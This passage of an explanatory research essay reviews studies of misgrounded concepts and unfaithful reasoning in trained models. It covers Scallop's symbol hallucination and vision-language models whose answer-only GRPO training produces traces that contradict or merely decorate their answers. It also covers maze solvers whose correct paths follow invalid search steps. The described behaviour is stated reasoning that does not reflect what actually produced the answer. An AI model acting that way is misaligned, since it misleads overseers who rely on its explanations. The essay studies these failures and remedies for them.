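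The raters often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 for margins, 0.34 for shapes and only 0.05 for textures. The raters needed no botanical training and spent about eight seconds on each question, so their ratings are weak evidence about any particular leaf. But if they disagreed about texture because people can't tell from a photograph whether a leaf is smooth or glossy, Scallop's networks may not be able to detect the difference either.

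The figures are also lower than they would be for Scallop's symbols in general, because the researchers chose cases only from the questions in CLUTRR and CLEVR that Gemini failed, about a quarter of the total. If Gemini had read the symbols correctly and the program had been sound, the answer would have been right and the case would have been excluded. The selection therefore favors inputs that are hard to read and questions that the program handles badly.

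In one CLUTRR story, Gemini extracted the family relationships correctly, but the program couldn't deduce the answer from them. Scallop got the right answer by inventing a fact, that Benjamin is the son of Timothy. If a program gives the wrong answer when its symbols are true, a system can only get the right answer from it by using false symbols. The 0% for CLUTRR may therefore be due as much to the program as to Scallop.

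"Symbol hallucination" is a broader term than "reasoning shortcut" because Stein and colleagues deliberately include cases where the program is faulty. In a reasoning shortcut, the intended meaning passes the check along with its rivals. If the program is faulty, the intended meaning fails and a rival passes, so a perfect score is evidence that the model has not learned the intended meaning. This is worse for an overseer, and it is realistic because people who write rules for complicated tasks will make mistakes.

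Some mismatches are less worrying. In a CLEVR picture, Scallop classified a large blue sphere as small, but the program didn't use that object to answer the question. Mistakes like this still show that the network hasn't fully learned the difference between large and small.

### A confusion in the literature

In their survey, Marconato and colleagues incorrectly describe this experiment as one in which prompted language models wrote the programs and hallucinated the symbols. In the original paper, the hallucinated symbols come from Scallop, the trained system, whose program is fixed in advance. Stein and colleagues recommend the prompted models as an alternative to it.

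The mistake matters because the survey presents symbol hallucination as its closest evidence for shortcuts in language models. The experiment fits the pretraining objection better. Nobody trained Gemini on the species labels, so no training pushed its symbols towards whatever would give the right species. If it misread a leaf or the decision tree was faulty, the answer was wrong and the failure was visible. Scallop's training removed many of the wrong answers without necessarily correcting the symbols behind them.

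The study doesn't establish that Gemini's symbols were good, because it measured how often Scallop's symbols were true but not how often Gemini's were. Raters also preferred Gemini's description of the leaf by only a modest margin. The advantage may also disappear if developers then train the pretrained model on answers alone. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could bring the same problems back, but they expect a capable starting model to limit the damage.

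Larger foundation models closed much of the gap in accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 25% with 3 billion parameters to 90% with 72 billion on CLEVR, but only from 21.5% to 39% on leaves. This is roughly what we would expect if pretraining teaches models the size and color of objects better than the margins of leaves.

### How well pretrained models recognize visual concepts

Marconato and colleagues cite two studies as reasons for caution about the concepts that pretraining supplies. One, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), examines models that compute named concepts from an image and then use a simple learned layer to turn them into a label. Developers increasingly use vision-language models, rather than people, to annotate the concepts.

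The quality of these annotations varied widely. On photographs of birds, 97% of the concepts reported by the model Grounding DINO were present, and it found 90% of those present. On computer-generated scenes of simple colored objects, the corresponding figures for CLIP, the best of the three annotators, were 32% and 30%. A classifier that learned its concepts from CLIP still identified whether a scene contained a red pill with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, but its concepts scored 0.31 on a separate measure of accuracy, compared with 0.99 for a classifier with expert labels.

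Good labels with bad concepts characterize a reasoning shortcut, and because the last layer is learned, the closer comparison is to a joint reasoning shortcut. Here, however, the bad concepts probably came from poor annotations rather than from a rule that couldn't distinguish the right concepts from the wrong ones. Debole and colleagues doubt that the annotators lacked concepts of color and shape, and suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the annotators' training data. They also tested only fairly small models, which are now well out of date.

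The other study used Bongard problems, a set of 100 visual puzzles from 1970. Each puzzle has six simple diagrams on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state the rule that separates them. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 solved 43 of the 100, the most of any model they tested. The best of 20 human participants solved 68.

The researchers then gave the models the correct rule and asked which side's description fitted each diagram. o1 solved 44 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if it was right in at least two of three attempts. Of these 44, there were only 14 for which it could also classify all twelve diagrams and include the right rule in a list of possible rules. So o1 often stated a rule correctly but failed to apply it to the diagrams. It may have guessed a likely rule from the general look of the puzzle, or reproduced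 the solution from its training data, which may have included the puzzles.

One puzzle, about which side of a cavity in a shape a small circle is on, is very similar to the driving example. Several models' answers closely followed whether the circle was on the left or right of the whole diagram. For these models, "left of the cavity" seems to have meant something like "on the left of the picture". That is a misgrounded concept in a pretrained model, and it involves a very common word. But it isn't a reasoning shortcut, because the models got diagrams wrong, and training on correct answers for a varied set of diagrams would penalize the confusion.

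Current models are much better at simple visual tasks, but they still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The researchers had looked for questions that at least one model got wrong. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers used Claude Fable 5.2 to sort the wrong answers of all 18 models, and it classified 73% of them as failures of visual perception. The most common faults were misjudged positions, directions or paths, followed by miscounted objects. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

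Most of these errors look more like unreliable perception than misgrounded concepts. A model with the wrong concept of "left" should tend to fail several variants of the same question, but failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four variants correctly four times in a row for 80.5% of the groups, only slightly more than the 77.4% expected if its failures on different variants had been independent.

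But a misgrounded concept doesn't produce errors everywhere. A model that confuses "left of the cavity" with "left of the picture" gets every diagram right in which the two agree. It would fail only the variant that separates them, and other models with the same confusion would fail the same one. Kelly and colleagues found that failures of different models cluster on particular variants. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 attempts at that variant failed, while the other three variants together produced only 11 failures. That variant may simply have been a harder picture to read. Testing this would require varying the picture systematically and seeing how the answers change, as Wüst and colleagues could do with the circle.

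Other benchmarks leave more room for improvement. For 16% of the 2,876 perception questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), none of the eight models gave a correct answer in any of three runs, before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra to the comparison. Counting was the worst category, with 61.8% of questions unsolved. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting connected regions, people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. These failures are large, but an overseer with an answer key can see them because the answers are wrong. They are evidence against the idea that pretraining gives models all the visual concepts people have, but they don't show that models use wrong concepts when they answer correctly.

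### Whether different models converge on the same concepts

A stronger version of the pretraining objection is that capable learners tend towards the same concepts because they learn about the same world. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and train on more varied tasks. The natural abstraction hypothesis is, similarly, that many different minds in the same environment will settle on roughly the same concepts. If either is right, a capable model is unlikely to merge pedestrians and red lights into one concept.

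The main evidence comes from comparing models of images with models of text. Each model turns an input into a long list of numbers, its representation, and similar inputs usually get similar representations. Researchers take a set of n images with captions and give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each pair i, they find the k other pairs that are closest according to each model. If N(i) and M(i) are these two sets of neighbors, the agreement between the models is

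(1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

This is the average share of neighbors that the two models have in common. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, unrelated models would share about 1% by chance.

Huh and colleagues reported that vision and language models agreed more as the language models became more capable. Some of their measures compared the overall geometry of the representations rather than just the nearest neighbors. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such measures can rise without any real increase in agreement, because longer lists of numbers produce more similarity by chance and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match.

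To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, measured the agreement again, and counted only the agreement above that level. For one common global measure, the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbors, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

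*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this understates the convergence. It joins all the items into a single network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible, and finds that capable models increasingly agree on these links too, including those between distant groups. Agreement on the distances themselves is again much weaker.

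Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that agreement between image and text models collapses as the dataset grows, unless the number of neighbors grows with it. In a small collection, the nearest neighbors of a photograph of a dog may be other dogs, but in a very large one they might be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. They conclude that the models share a coarse structure, and that there is no evidence they converge on a fine one. They also found that agreement stops rising for recent language models.

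*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) disputes this last point. In their tests, the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, although image and text models still agree much less than two models of the same kind. Captions complicate all this work. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that imperfect captions weaken the measured agreement, and that correcting for them changes which models appear to agree most.

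Coarse convergence is probably enough for pedestrians and traffic lights, which differ in almost every respect, but it is less reassuring for smooth and finely toothed leaves. It also concerns what a representation contains, which may differ from what the model outputs. A system could represent pedestrians and red lights separately and still swap their names in its output, without changing any image's neighbors in the representation.

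*Natural Latents* (2025), a paper on the theory behind natural abstraction, addresses the ambiguity more directly. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but may explain them with different hidden variables. It links this to the philosopher Quine's point that models with identical predictions can have radically different internal structures. The paper then gives conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its variables are a function of the other's, which makes translation between them possible. It also proves that the result still holds when those conditions are only approximately met.

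An overseer needs the human concepts to be a function of the machine's. If a network merges pedestrians and red lights into one concept, that concept can be derived from the human ones, but an overseer can't tell from it which of the two is present. *Natural Latents* also argues that ample evidence already shows convergence between people and AI systems, but part of its case is the 2024 work by Huh and colleagues, which the later tests have narrowed.

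### Concepts for which people have no word

The pretraining objection depends on people having used a word many times, so it has much less force for a concept that nobody has named. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts changes over time, and "smartphone" wasn't in it a century ago. A capable model might benefit from distinctions that no person has drawn yet, such as between chess positions that look alike to every human player.

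If such a model has to explain itself in English, it may use the nearest existing word. That word would then mislead the overseer, because its ordinary uses give it a different meaning. If training instead leads the model to invent a term, the term's only uses are those in training. When that training checks only answers, the shortcut theorems again describe the model's situation.

The tests of convergence can't show whether unnamed concepts converge as well. They compare images with captions that people wrote, so they mostly measure agreement about things that people describe. Two machines might also converge on a concept that no human has, which would help them understand each other but wouldn't help the overseer understand them. The results in *Natural Latents* don't obviously apply either, since they concern agents that make the same predictions, and a person can't foresee what a much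 stronger chess engine can.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes creating new words for machine concepts, so that people and models can refer to them briefly and combine them with ordinary language. It acknowledges that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. People may be able to learn some of these concepts from examples, and the paper cites earlier work that tried to teach chess champions the superhuman strategies of the program AlphaZero. If a champion then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions, that would be some evidence that they shared its concept, but a different concept might still lead to the same moves in every position tested.

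## Vision-language models rewarded only for correct answers

Stein and colleagues acknowledged that training a pretrained model on answers alone could bring back the false symbols they had found in Scallop. Several groups have since trained vision-language models this way. The model receives an image and a question, writes a description of what it sees, and then gives an answer. The description corresponds to the driving model's concepts, and the answer to its action. The reward depends only on the answer, so if the model writes that a lamp is closer to the camera than a pillow, nothing in the training checks whether this is true.

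No other use of large models comes as close to the original setting, but there is one important difference. The driving model's logical layer sees only the concepts, so the car cannot stop unless the network reports something that calls for stopping. A vision-language model still has the image available when it answers. If x is the image and question, t the description and y the answer, then

p(y | x) = Σ_t p(y | x, t) · p(t | x)

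The driving model's formula has the same structure, except that its last step, p(y | c; K), doesn't include x. A vision-language model's last step does include x, so the model can give an answer that doesn't match its description.

### How GRPO works

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often five, and a program scores each one. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) gave half a point for a correct answer and half a point for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format.

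GRPO then compares each response with the rest of its group. If r_i is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the response's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Suppose all five responses have the right format and two have the right answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.245. The two correct responses get an advantage of about +1.22 and the other three about −0.82. If all five rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

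The last step makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, write the quantity to be maximized as the average, over the N responses in a group, of

min(s_i A_i, clip(s_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here s_i is the probability of the response under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a good response by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. The final term, a penalty with weight β, discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training.

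The advantage applies to the whole response, so training makes the description and the answer more or less likely together. If one of the two correct responses contains a true description and the other a false one, both descriptions get the same advantage of +1.22.

GRPO can still favor true descriptions. For example, if true descriptions lead to correct answers 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time, the true ones will receive more reward on average. But if the model works out its answer directly from the image, both may lead to correct answers equally often, and the reward will not favor either. The penalty for drifting then tends to keep the descriptions as they were, whether or not they were accurate.

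### Shortcuts and decoration

A model can give a correct answer with a false description for two different reasons. In one case, which is a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, the answer depends on the description. Suppose a model writes "larger" for whichever object is closer to the camera and bases its answers on that word. It will answer questions about distance correctly, but it will go wrong when somebody asks about size, because its concept "larger" is misgrounded.

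In the other case, the model doesn't use its description to reach the answer. It might write that the lamp is larger and still answer correctly because it judged the distance directly from the image. Correcting the description would then not change the answer.

The shortcut is faithful but misgrounded, as defined earlier, while the decoration is unfaithful. An overseer who discovers what "larger" means to the first model can understand its answers, but knowing exactly what the second model's words mean would help little. Changing the description while keeping the image the same tests whether p(y | x, t) in the formula above depends on t, which shows which case applies.

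### Descriptions that contradict the answer

Kancheti and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 45,000 reasoning traces from a larger model. They then trained it with GRPO on about 49,000 multiple-choice questions. Their tests used roughly 6,300 questions from seven benchmarks, on topics such as position, depth and movement.

| Model | Accuracy | Traces that contradict the answer | Visual claims judged true |
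|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answering directly | 64.2% | – | – |
| Original, prompted to reason | 59.7% | – | – |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 57.7% | 7.4% | – |
| After answer-only GRPO | 65.2% | 26.1% | 72.7% |
| After GRPO with a consistency constraint | 66.2% | 0.5% | – |
| After GRPO with all constraints | 67.2% | 1.7% | 86.0% |

After answer-only training, about a quarter of the reasoning traces contradicted the model's final answer. In one example, the model wrote that there were two giraffes in a picture of three, then correctly answered "3". In another, it argued that the lamp was closer than the pillow, then correctly chose the pillow. The abstract gives the contradiction rate as 24.5%, but the results and conclusion give 26.1%. The paper doesn't explain the lower figure, which may come from an earlier version of the analysis.

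Contradictions rose from 7.4% to 26.1% during training. The score for visual claims means that, in the average trace, over a quarter of the statements about the image were false. Kancheti and colleagues compare this score with those of other trained models, one of which scored 81.9%, but not with the original model's. The descriptions may have been just as inaccurate before training, so the score doesn't establish that answer-only training made them worse.

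Another model, GPT-5.4, judged both the contradictions and the visual claims. For contradictions, it read the reasoning and the answer without seeing the image, and it was instructed to count reasoning that ended ambiguously as inconsistent. Some of the 26.1% may therefore be vague rather than contradictory. The paper cites an appendix for the validation of the visual-claim judgments against human annotations, but that appendix instead measures how well two models agree on whether answers are correct.

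A neuro-symbolic predictor cannot contradict itself in this way. If a trace supports "lamp" but the model answers "pillow", the answer did not follow the trace's conclusion. The 26.1% is therefore mostly evidence of decoration. Strict shortcuts, in which a false description leads to the right choice, would be among the traces that agree with their answers, but Kancheti and colleagues do not report how common such shortcuts are.

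The original model was more accurate when it answered directly than when it reasoned first, and fine-tuning on traces lowered its accuracy further. Answer-only GRPO brought accuracy back to about the level of direct answers. These results suggest that contradictions may have increased because the model learned to disregard its own description when the image pointed to a different answer. Kancheti and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain how answers could improve while the reasoning agreed with them less often.

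Sun and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect in a task with known correct labels. Their model is given an image and a request, such as "something to hold soapy water", and draws a box around a suitable object. The reward depends on how much the box overlaps the correct one. The model also names the object, but the name doesn't affect the reward.

The share of 10,000 test responses with a correct box but the wrong name rose from 4.0% before GRPO to 5.0% after 500 training steps. Among correct boxes alone, the share with the wrong name rose from 6.5% to 7.9%. It was 15.8% among the 539 boxes that were correct only after training, but comparing this with the original 6.5% probably exaggerates the effect, because those cases were difficult for the model before training.

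The model writes the label after the box coordinates, so the box cannot depend on the written label. The box could still depend on the object named in the earlier reasoning, but Sun and colleagues scored only the final label. Their examples include a pair of scissors labeled a knife and a tray labeled a bucket, both with the right box.

### Rewarding the description

The obvious remedy is to reward the description as well as the answer. Kancheti and colleagues propose Faithful GRPO, which maximizes the ordinary reward subject to three minimum scores. The reasoning must support the answer in at least 95% of cases, at least 95% of visual claims must be true, and the boxes the model draws around objects must score at least 0.7 for how closely they match the correct boxes.

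Each requirement k has a weight, λ_k, that increases while the model falls short and decreases once it meets the target. After each batch,

λ_k ← λ_k + 0.05 · (τ_k − c_k)

where τ_k is the target and c_k the average score in the batch. If 75% of the traces support their answers, the weight on consistency rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. The weights stay between 0 and 5. GRPO then uses the combined advantage

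A = A_task + λ_C A_C + λ_S A_S + λ_G A_G

for consistency (C), true claims (S) and boxes (G). It normalizes each score within its group before adding them up, so that a score with a large spread doesn't drown out the others. Consistency and true claims count only when the answer is right. Otherwise, the model could meet the targets with coherent, accurate descriptions followed by wrong answers.

This cut contradictions to 1.7% and raised the share of true visual claims to 86.0%. Accuracy also rose by 2 points over answer-only training, so the model didn't have to contradict itself to answer well. When Kancheti and colleagues instead added the consistency and box scores directly to the reward, contradictions fell to 4.2% and accuracy dropped slightly, to 65.0%.

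The consistency requirement alone reduced contradictions to 0.5%. But it does not rule out strict shortcuts, because a false description that supports the right answer still receives the full reward. It may even encourage them, because a model that correctly identifies the pillow as closer from the image can pass the judge's check by inventing any reason for choosing it. Consistency also does not show that the answer depends on the description, since the model could select an answer first and then write a description to match.

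The requirement for true claims addresses this more directly. During training, another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, checks each visual sentence against the image, which amounts to labeling the concepts automatically. If this judge has a misgrounded concept, the model will learn the same mistake. GPT-5.4 did the final evaluation, so the improvement cannot come only from Qwen's peculiarities, although the two judges may share some errors. Even after this training, only 60.1% of the visual claims were true on MindCube, a benchmark that requires combining several views of a scene, compared with 37.3% after answer-only training.

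Sun and colleagues designed a reward that needs no labels for the reasoning. They take the reasoning the model has written, replace its answer with the correct one, and measure the average probability that the model gives to each piece of that answer:

R_think = (1/L) Σ_j π_θ(a*_j | x, t, a*_1, …, a*_{j−1})

Here a*_1 to a*_L are the pieces, or tokens, of the correct answer. The responses in a group share the same image, so differences in this score reflect how much each description helps the model reach the correct answer. A further reward multiplies R_think by the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, minus 0.1. This penalizes a response whose reasoning supports the correct answer but whose box misses the object.

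With both additions, the share of correct object names rose from 83.7% to 86.6% for typical requests, and from 71.5% to 75.0% for unusual ones, such as using a chair to reach a light bulb. But R_think measures whether a description is useful to the model, not whether it is true. If the model has learned to use "larger" for "closer", writing "larger" in the right places will raise the score. This reward could therefore turn decoration into a strict shortcut by making the answer depend on false words.

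A different reward ties the words to places in the image. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a model to add a point or a box whenever it mentions an important object, as in "the blue mug" followed by four coordinates. They use a separate system to outline the objects needed for each question. During GRPO, the model gets extra reward when its points fall inside the right outlines or its boxes overlap the right regions. For boxes, each object's score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct region, divided by the total area the two cover. A missing object scores zero.

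Their 4-billion-parameter model matched and sometimes beat a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family on questions about spatial relationships. The reward scores objects but not the relations between them. It would penalize a model that wrote "pedestrian" and put the box on a traffic light, but it would not directly penalize one that boxed the lamp and the pillow correctly and then claimed the wrong one was closer. The reward also ignores any extra objects the model mentions, since some may be useful evidence that the outlines left out.

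### Better scores without training images

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training that improves a model's answers to questions about images also improves its visual perception, by replacing every training image with a plain gray rectangle. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems under four conditions, then tested all the models on 601 new problems with the real diagrams. Before this training, the model answered 17.5% correctly.

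| Training input alongside the question | Gain in accuracy | Share of the gain from real images |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 points | 100% |
| Caption describing the image | 17.1 points | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 points | 57% |
| Gray image | 12.5 points | 52% |

Training on gray images produced about half of the gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it produced 78%, although this figure comes from a single training run and has a confidence interval of 64% to 92%.

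Some of the improvement came from clearer answers, since the original 3-billion-parameter model often gave none that a program could extract. But gray training still produced 51% of the gain on the 497 problems where the original model had given a usable answer. None of the models improved by more than 5 points when the test images were also missing. The trained models therefore used the diagrams in the test, even though some had never seen a diagram during GRPO. Ye and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen ways of answering that don't use the image, and that these also help when an image is available.

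The gain in correct answers was therefore poor evidence of better visual concepts. To measure the concepts more directly, Ye and colleagues asked the models to read coordinates from plots. When an arrow marked the point, training on geometry problems with real images raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 32.0% to 46.3%. When the question gave only the point's name, so that the model had to find it, the score rose by 1.8 percentage points from 45.5%, which they judged equivalent to zero.

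This second skill got worse in longer training runs. In two runs of 400 steps with real images, accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. The ability to find named points improved slightly at first, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%, below where it had started. These runs differed from the shorter ones in several ways, such as also changing the part of the model that processes images, so the length of training may not be the only cause. Ordinary training of the larger model for 100 steps improved this skill by 3.5 points, so the loss is not inevitable.

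The models trained on gray images made mostly the same errors across three separate runs. Each run failed 45 to 51 pairs of coordinate questions that the original model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. Of 40 individual questions that all three runs got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer to 39. The most common error, made 14 times, was to answer 1 when the coordinate was −1.

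A model that drops minus signs has something like a misgrounded concept of a coordinate, which responds to distance from zero but not direction. This would do little harm on geometry problems, whose answers are mostly lengths and angles, so it could survive training and cause errors only on plots with negative numbers. This is speculative, because many of the wrong answers fit more than one explanation. Models trained on real images also made many of the same errors, so the gray images were not the cause.

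### Testing with pairs of images

The coordinate questions come in pairs that share the same wording but differ by one fact in the image. In one example, a plot contains eight labeled points, and the task is to find the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second plot, only K8 has moved, to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, so the answer is now 6.

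A model scores on a pair only if it gets both questions right:

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ_j C_{j,a} · C_{j,b}

where N is the number of pairs, and C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer must answer both questions in the same way. If it answers −1, it gets the first right and the second wrong. Its accuracy on single questions could be as high as 50%, but its pair accuracy is exactly zero.

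The test can also expose some misgrounded concepts. Suppose a model finds K8 but reads its y-coordinate instead of its x-coordinate. In the first plot, both coordinates are −1, so the model still answers correctly. In the second, only the y-coordinate is −1, so the model gives the wrong answer. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the digit sums worked for the same reason.

The K8 pair would not expose a model that always chose K8 for an irrelevant reason, such as its color. Ye and colleagues therefore included pairs in which a different point becomes the lowest, and others in which the image changes but the answer doesn't. But no set of pairs can expose a misgrounded concept that leaves every answer correct. A model that mislabels K8 as "K3" but always reads the right coordinate would pass them all. Catching this error requires a question about the concept itself, and Ye and colleagues separately asked which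 labeled point is lowest.

### Tasks that require looking

Ye and colleagues then used plots like these for training. They kept GRPO and the usual reward for a correct answer in the right format, but chose questions that a model could almost never answer correctly without the image. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it mainly on plots with 20. The model's accuracy at finding a point from a description, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", rose from 42.5% to 87.5%.

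This figure counts single questions. On pairs where the same point moves, as K8 does, the model got both questions right for 14 of 50 pairs before training and 40 of 50 afterwards. On pairs where a different point becomes the answer, it went from 13 to 39 of 50. It also named the right point more often, going from 82.5% to 98.5%, but the training included questions of this kind, which were in effect concept labels.

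Training on gray versions of the same plots produced no improvement, but this comparison is of limited use because the model received almost no reward for correct answers and so had little to learn from. Without the image, the original model had about a 0.3% chance of answering correctly. If every response has that chance, a group of five contains at least one correct answer only about 1.5% of the time.

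A better comparison kept the plots but added captions that often gave away the answer. Within 30 steps, the models with captions were answering 97% to 98% of the training questions correctly, about as many as the models without captions, so the reward alone would have shown almost no difference between them. But their scores for finding points in new plots from the image alone had risen by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the models without captions. The reward was also a poor guide to when the model had finished learning, because it passed 97% by step 13 while the ability to find points kept improving until about step 75.

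This approach resembles changing the rules or the data in a neuro-symbolic task so that fewer wrong maps still give correct answers. But after 30 steps of training only on plots, the model's score on ordinary visual questions fell from 50.9% to 41.9%. When plots made up a third of the training data, the model kept most of the new skill and scored 51.9% on the ordinary questions. Changing one fact is also much easier in an artificial plot than in a photograph of a street.

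Another way to discourage a model from ignoring the image is to penalize it for being confident without one. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, compare the probability of a response when the model can see the image with its probability when they block access to it:

gain = log [ p(y | image, question) / p(y | no image, question) ]

If a response has a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.5 without it, the gain is only 0.18. If the probability without the image is 0.01, the gain is about 4.1. Their training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses rather than using GRPO, favors responses with a large gain. This should help with a model that calls every apple red because apples usually are. But it wouldn't catch the driving model's mistake, because a network that reports "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian depends entirely on the image, so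 its gain would be high.

### Whether the answer uses the description

Models that mark the parts of an image they are reasoning about provide some evidence on whether answers depend on descriptions. *iVGR* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined two such models. DeepEyes chooses a region, which a program crops and shows to the model as an additional image. TreeVGR only writes the region's coordinates in its reasoning. The researchers labeled the correct regions by hand for one benchmark of high-resolution images, then compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy when it reasoned in words alone.

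DeepEyes gave better answers than it did when reasoning in words if it chose regions well, and worse answers if it chose them badly. This is consistent with the answer depending on the region, since the model receives a new image of it. TreeVGR gave worse answers when it wrote coordinates than when it used plain words, however accurate the coordinates were. The coordinates may have contributed little to the answers, and producing them may have distracted the model from the question. These are only correlations, because the researchers grouped questions by the quality of the regions and did not move the regions. Questions may also be easier to answer when the object is easy to find.

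Neither of the two main studies settles whether false claims in written reasoning are decoration or strict shortcuts. Ye and colleagues limited the models to 32 tokens for each answer about a plot, which left little room for a description. Their image pairs show whether an answer changes with the image, but they don't test written reasoning. Kancheti and colleagues collected long descriptions but did not alter them to see whether the answers changed. The contradictions they found between traces and answers suggest decoration, but a false claim in a trace that agrees with its answer could be either decoration or a strict shortcut.

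A fairly simple experiment could test whether the descriptions affect the answer. One could take a trace that wrongly calls the pillow larger and correctly concludes that it is closer, rewrite it to call the lamp larger, remove the conclusion, and let the model answer again from the same image. If the model still chose the pillow, its claim about size probably hadn't affected the answer. If it switched to the lamp, the claim had affected the answer, and the next step would be to test whether the model uses "larger" in the same wrong way in other images.

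## Reasoning text whose words do not carry their usual meaning

Testing what a model's words mean is much easier when the model solves mazes than when it describes photographs, because English is vague and nobody has a complete list of what a street scene contains. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm in a notation strict enough for a program to check every line.

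### Search steps written as text

The algorithm, called A*, finds a shortest path through a maze. It keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has finished exploring. It gives each cell n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h(n) is the distance from the cell to the goal if there were no walls. A* takes the open cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbors to the open list. It repeats this until it closes the goal.

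Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The line "create 1 4 c1 c2" means that the search has added the cell (1, 4), which is one step from the start and at least two steps from the goal, to the open list. The same line with "close" instead of "create" means that the search has moved the cell to the closed list. A trace for a 30-by-30 maze can contain hundreds of such lines, followed by the path.

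The checker replays the model's trace and keeps its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects the whole trace if even one line opens a wall, opens a cell that isn't next to the last one closed, or closes a cell that was never open. It also rejects traces that never reach the goal or that lead to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

The models had about 380 million parameters and no pretraining, so they learned the notation only from the 500,000 solved mazes in their training data. One model trained on loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, and another on grids with randomly placed walls. The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new mazes of the kind it trained on, and 97.7% of its correct answers followed a valid trace. For the random-wall model, the corresponding figures were 56.2% and 81.1%.

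Almost one in five of the random-wall model's correct answers followed a trace with at least one step that broke the rules. The gap between correct answers and valid traces was wider on difficult mazes. Another model, trained on only 50,000 Wilson mazes, solved 16.2% of mazes that needed much longer traces than any in its training data, and barely half of those correct answers followed a valid trace.

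A trace can be invalid without being misgrounded. Across traces with right and wrong answers, the most common first error was a malformed line that the checker couldn't read. A model can also make a mistake while exploring a dead end without affecting the correct path. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee correct steps. However, these errors alone don't show that the word "close" has come to mean something else.

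The random-wall model's steps got much worse when it was rewarded only for correct paths. Valmeekam and colleagues trained it further with GRPO, the method used on the vision-language models. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a share of all mazes, correct answers after invalid traces rose from about 11% to 50%, and correct answers after valid traces fell from about 46% to 39%. The Wilson model also got better at finding paths, but around 98% of its correct answers still followed a valid trace, so rewarding only the answer allows bad steps but does not always produce them.

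### Steps from the wrong maze

The researchers then shuffled the traces in the training data. Each example now contained a maze, the correct path through it, and the A* trace for an unrelated maze. The traces still followed the notation, but their coordinates described the wrong grid.

| Training data | Wilson mazes solved | Other loop-free mazes solved | Caves solved | Random-wall mazes solved |
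|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, answers only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
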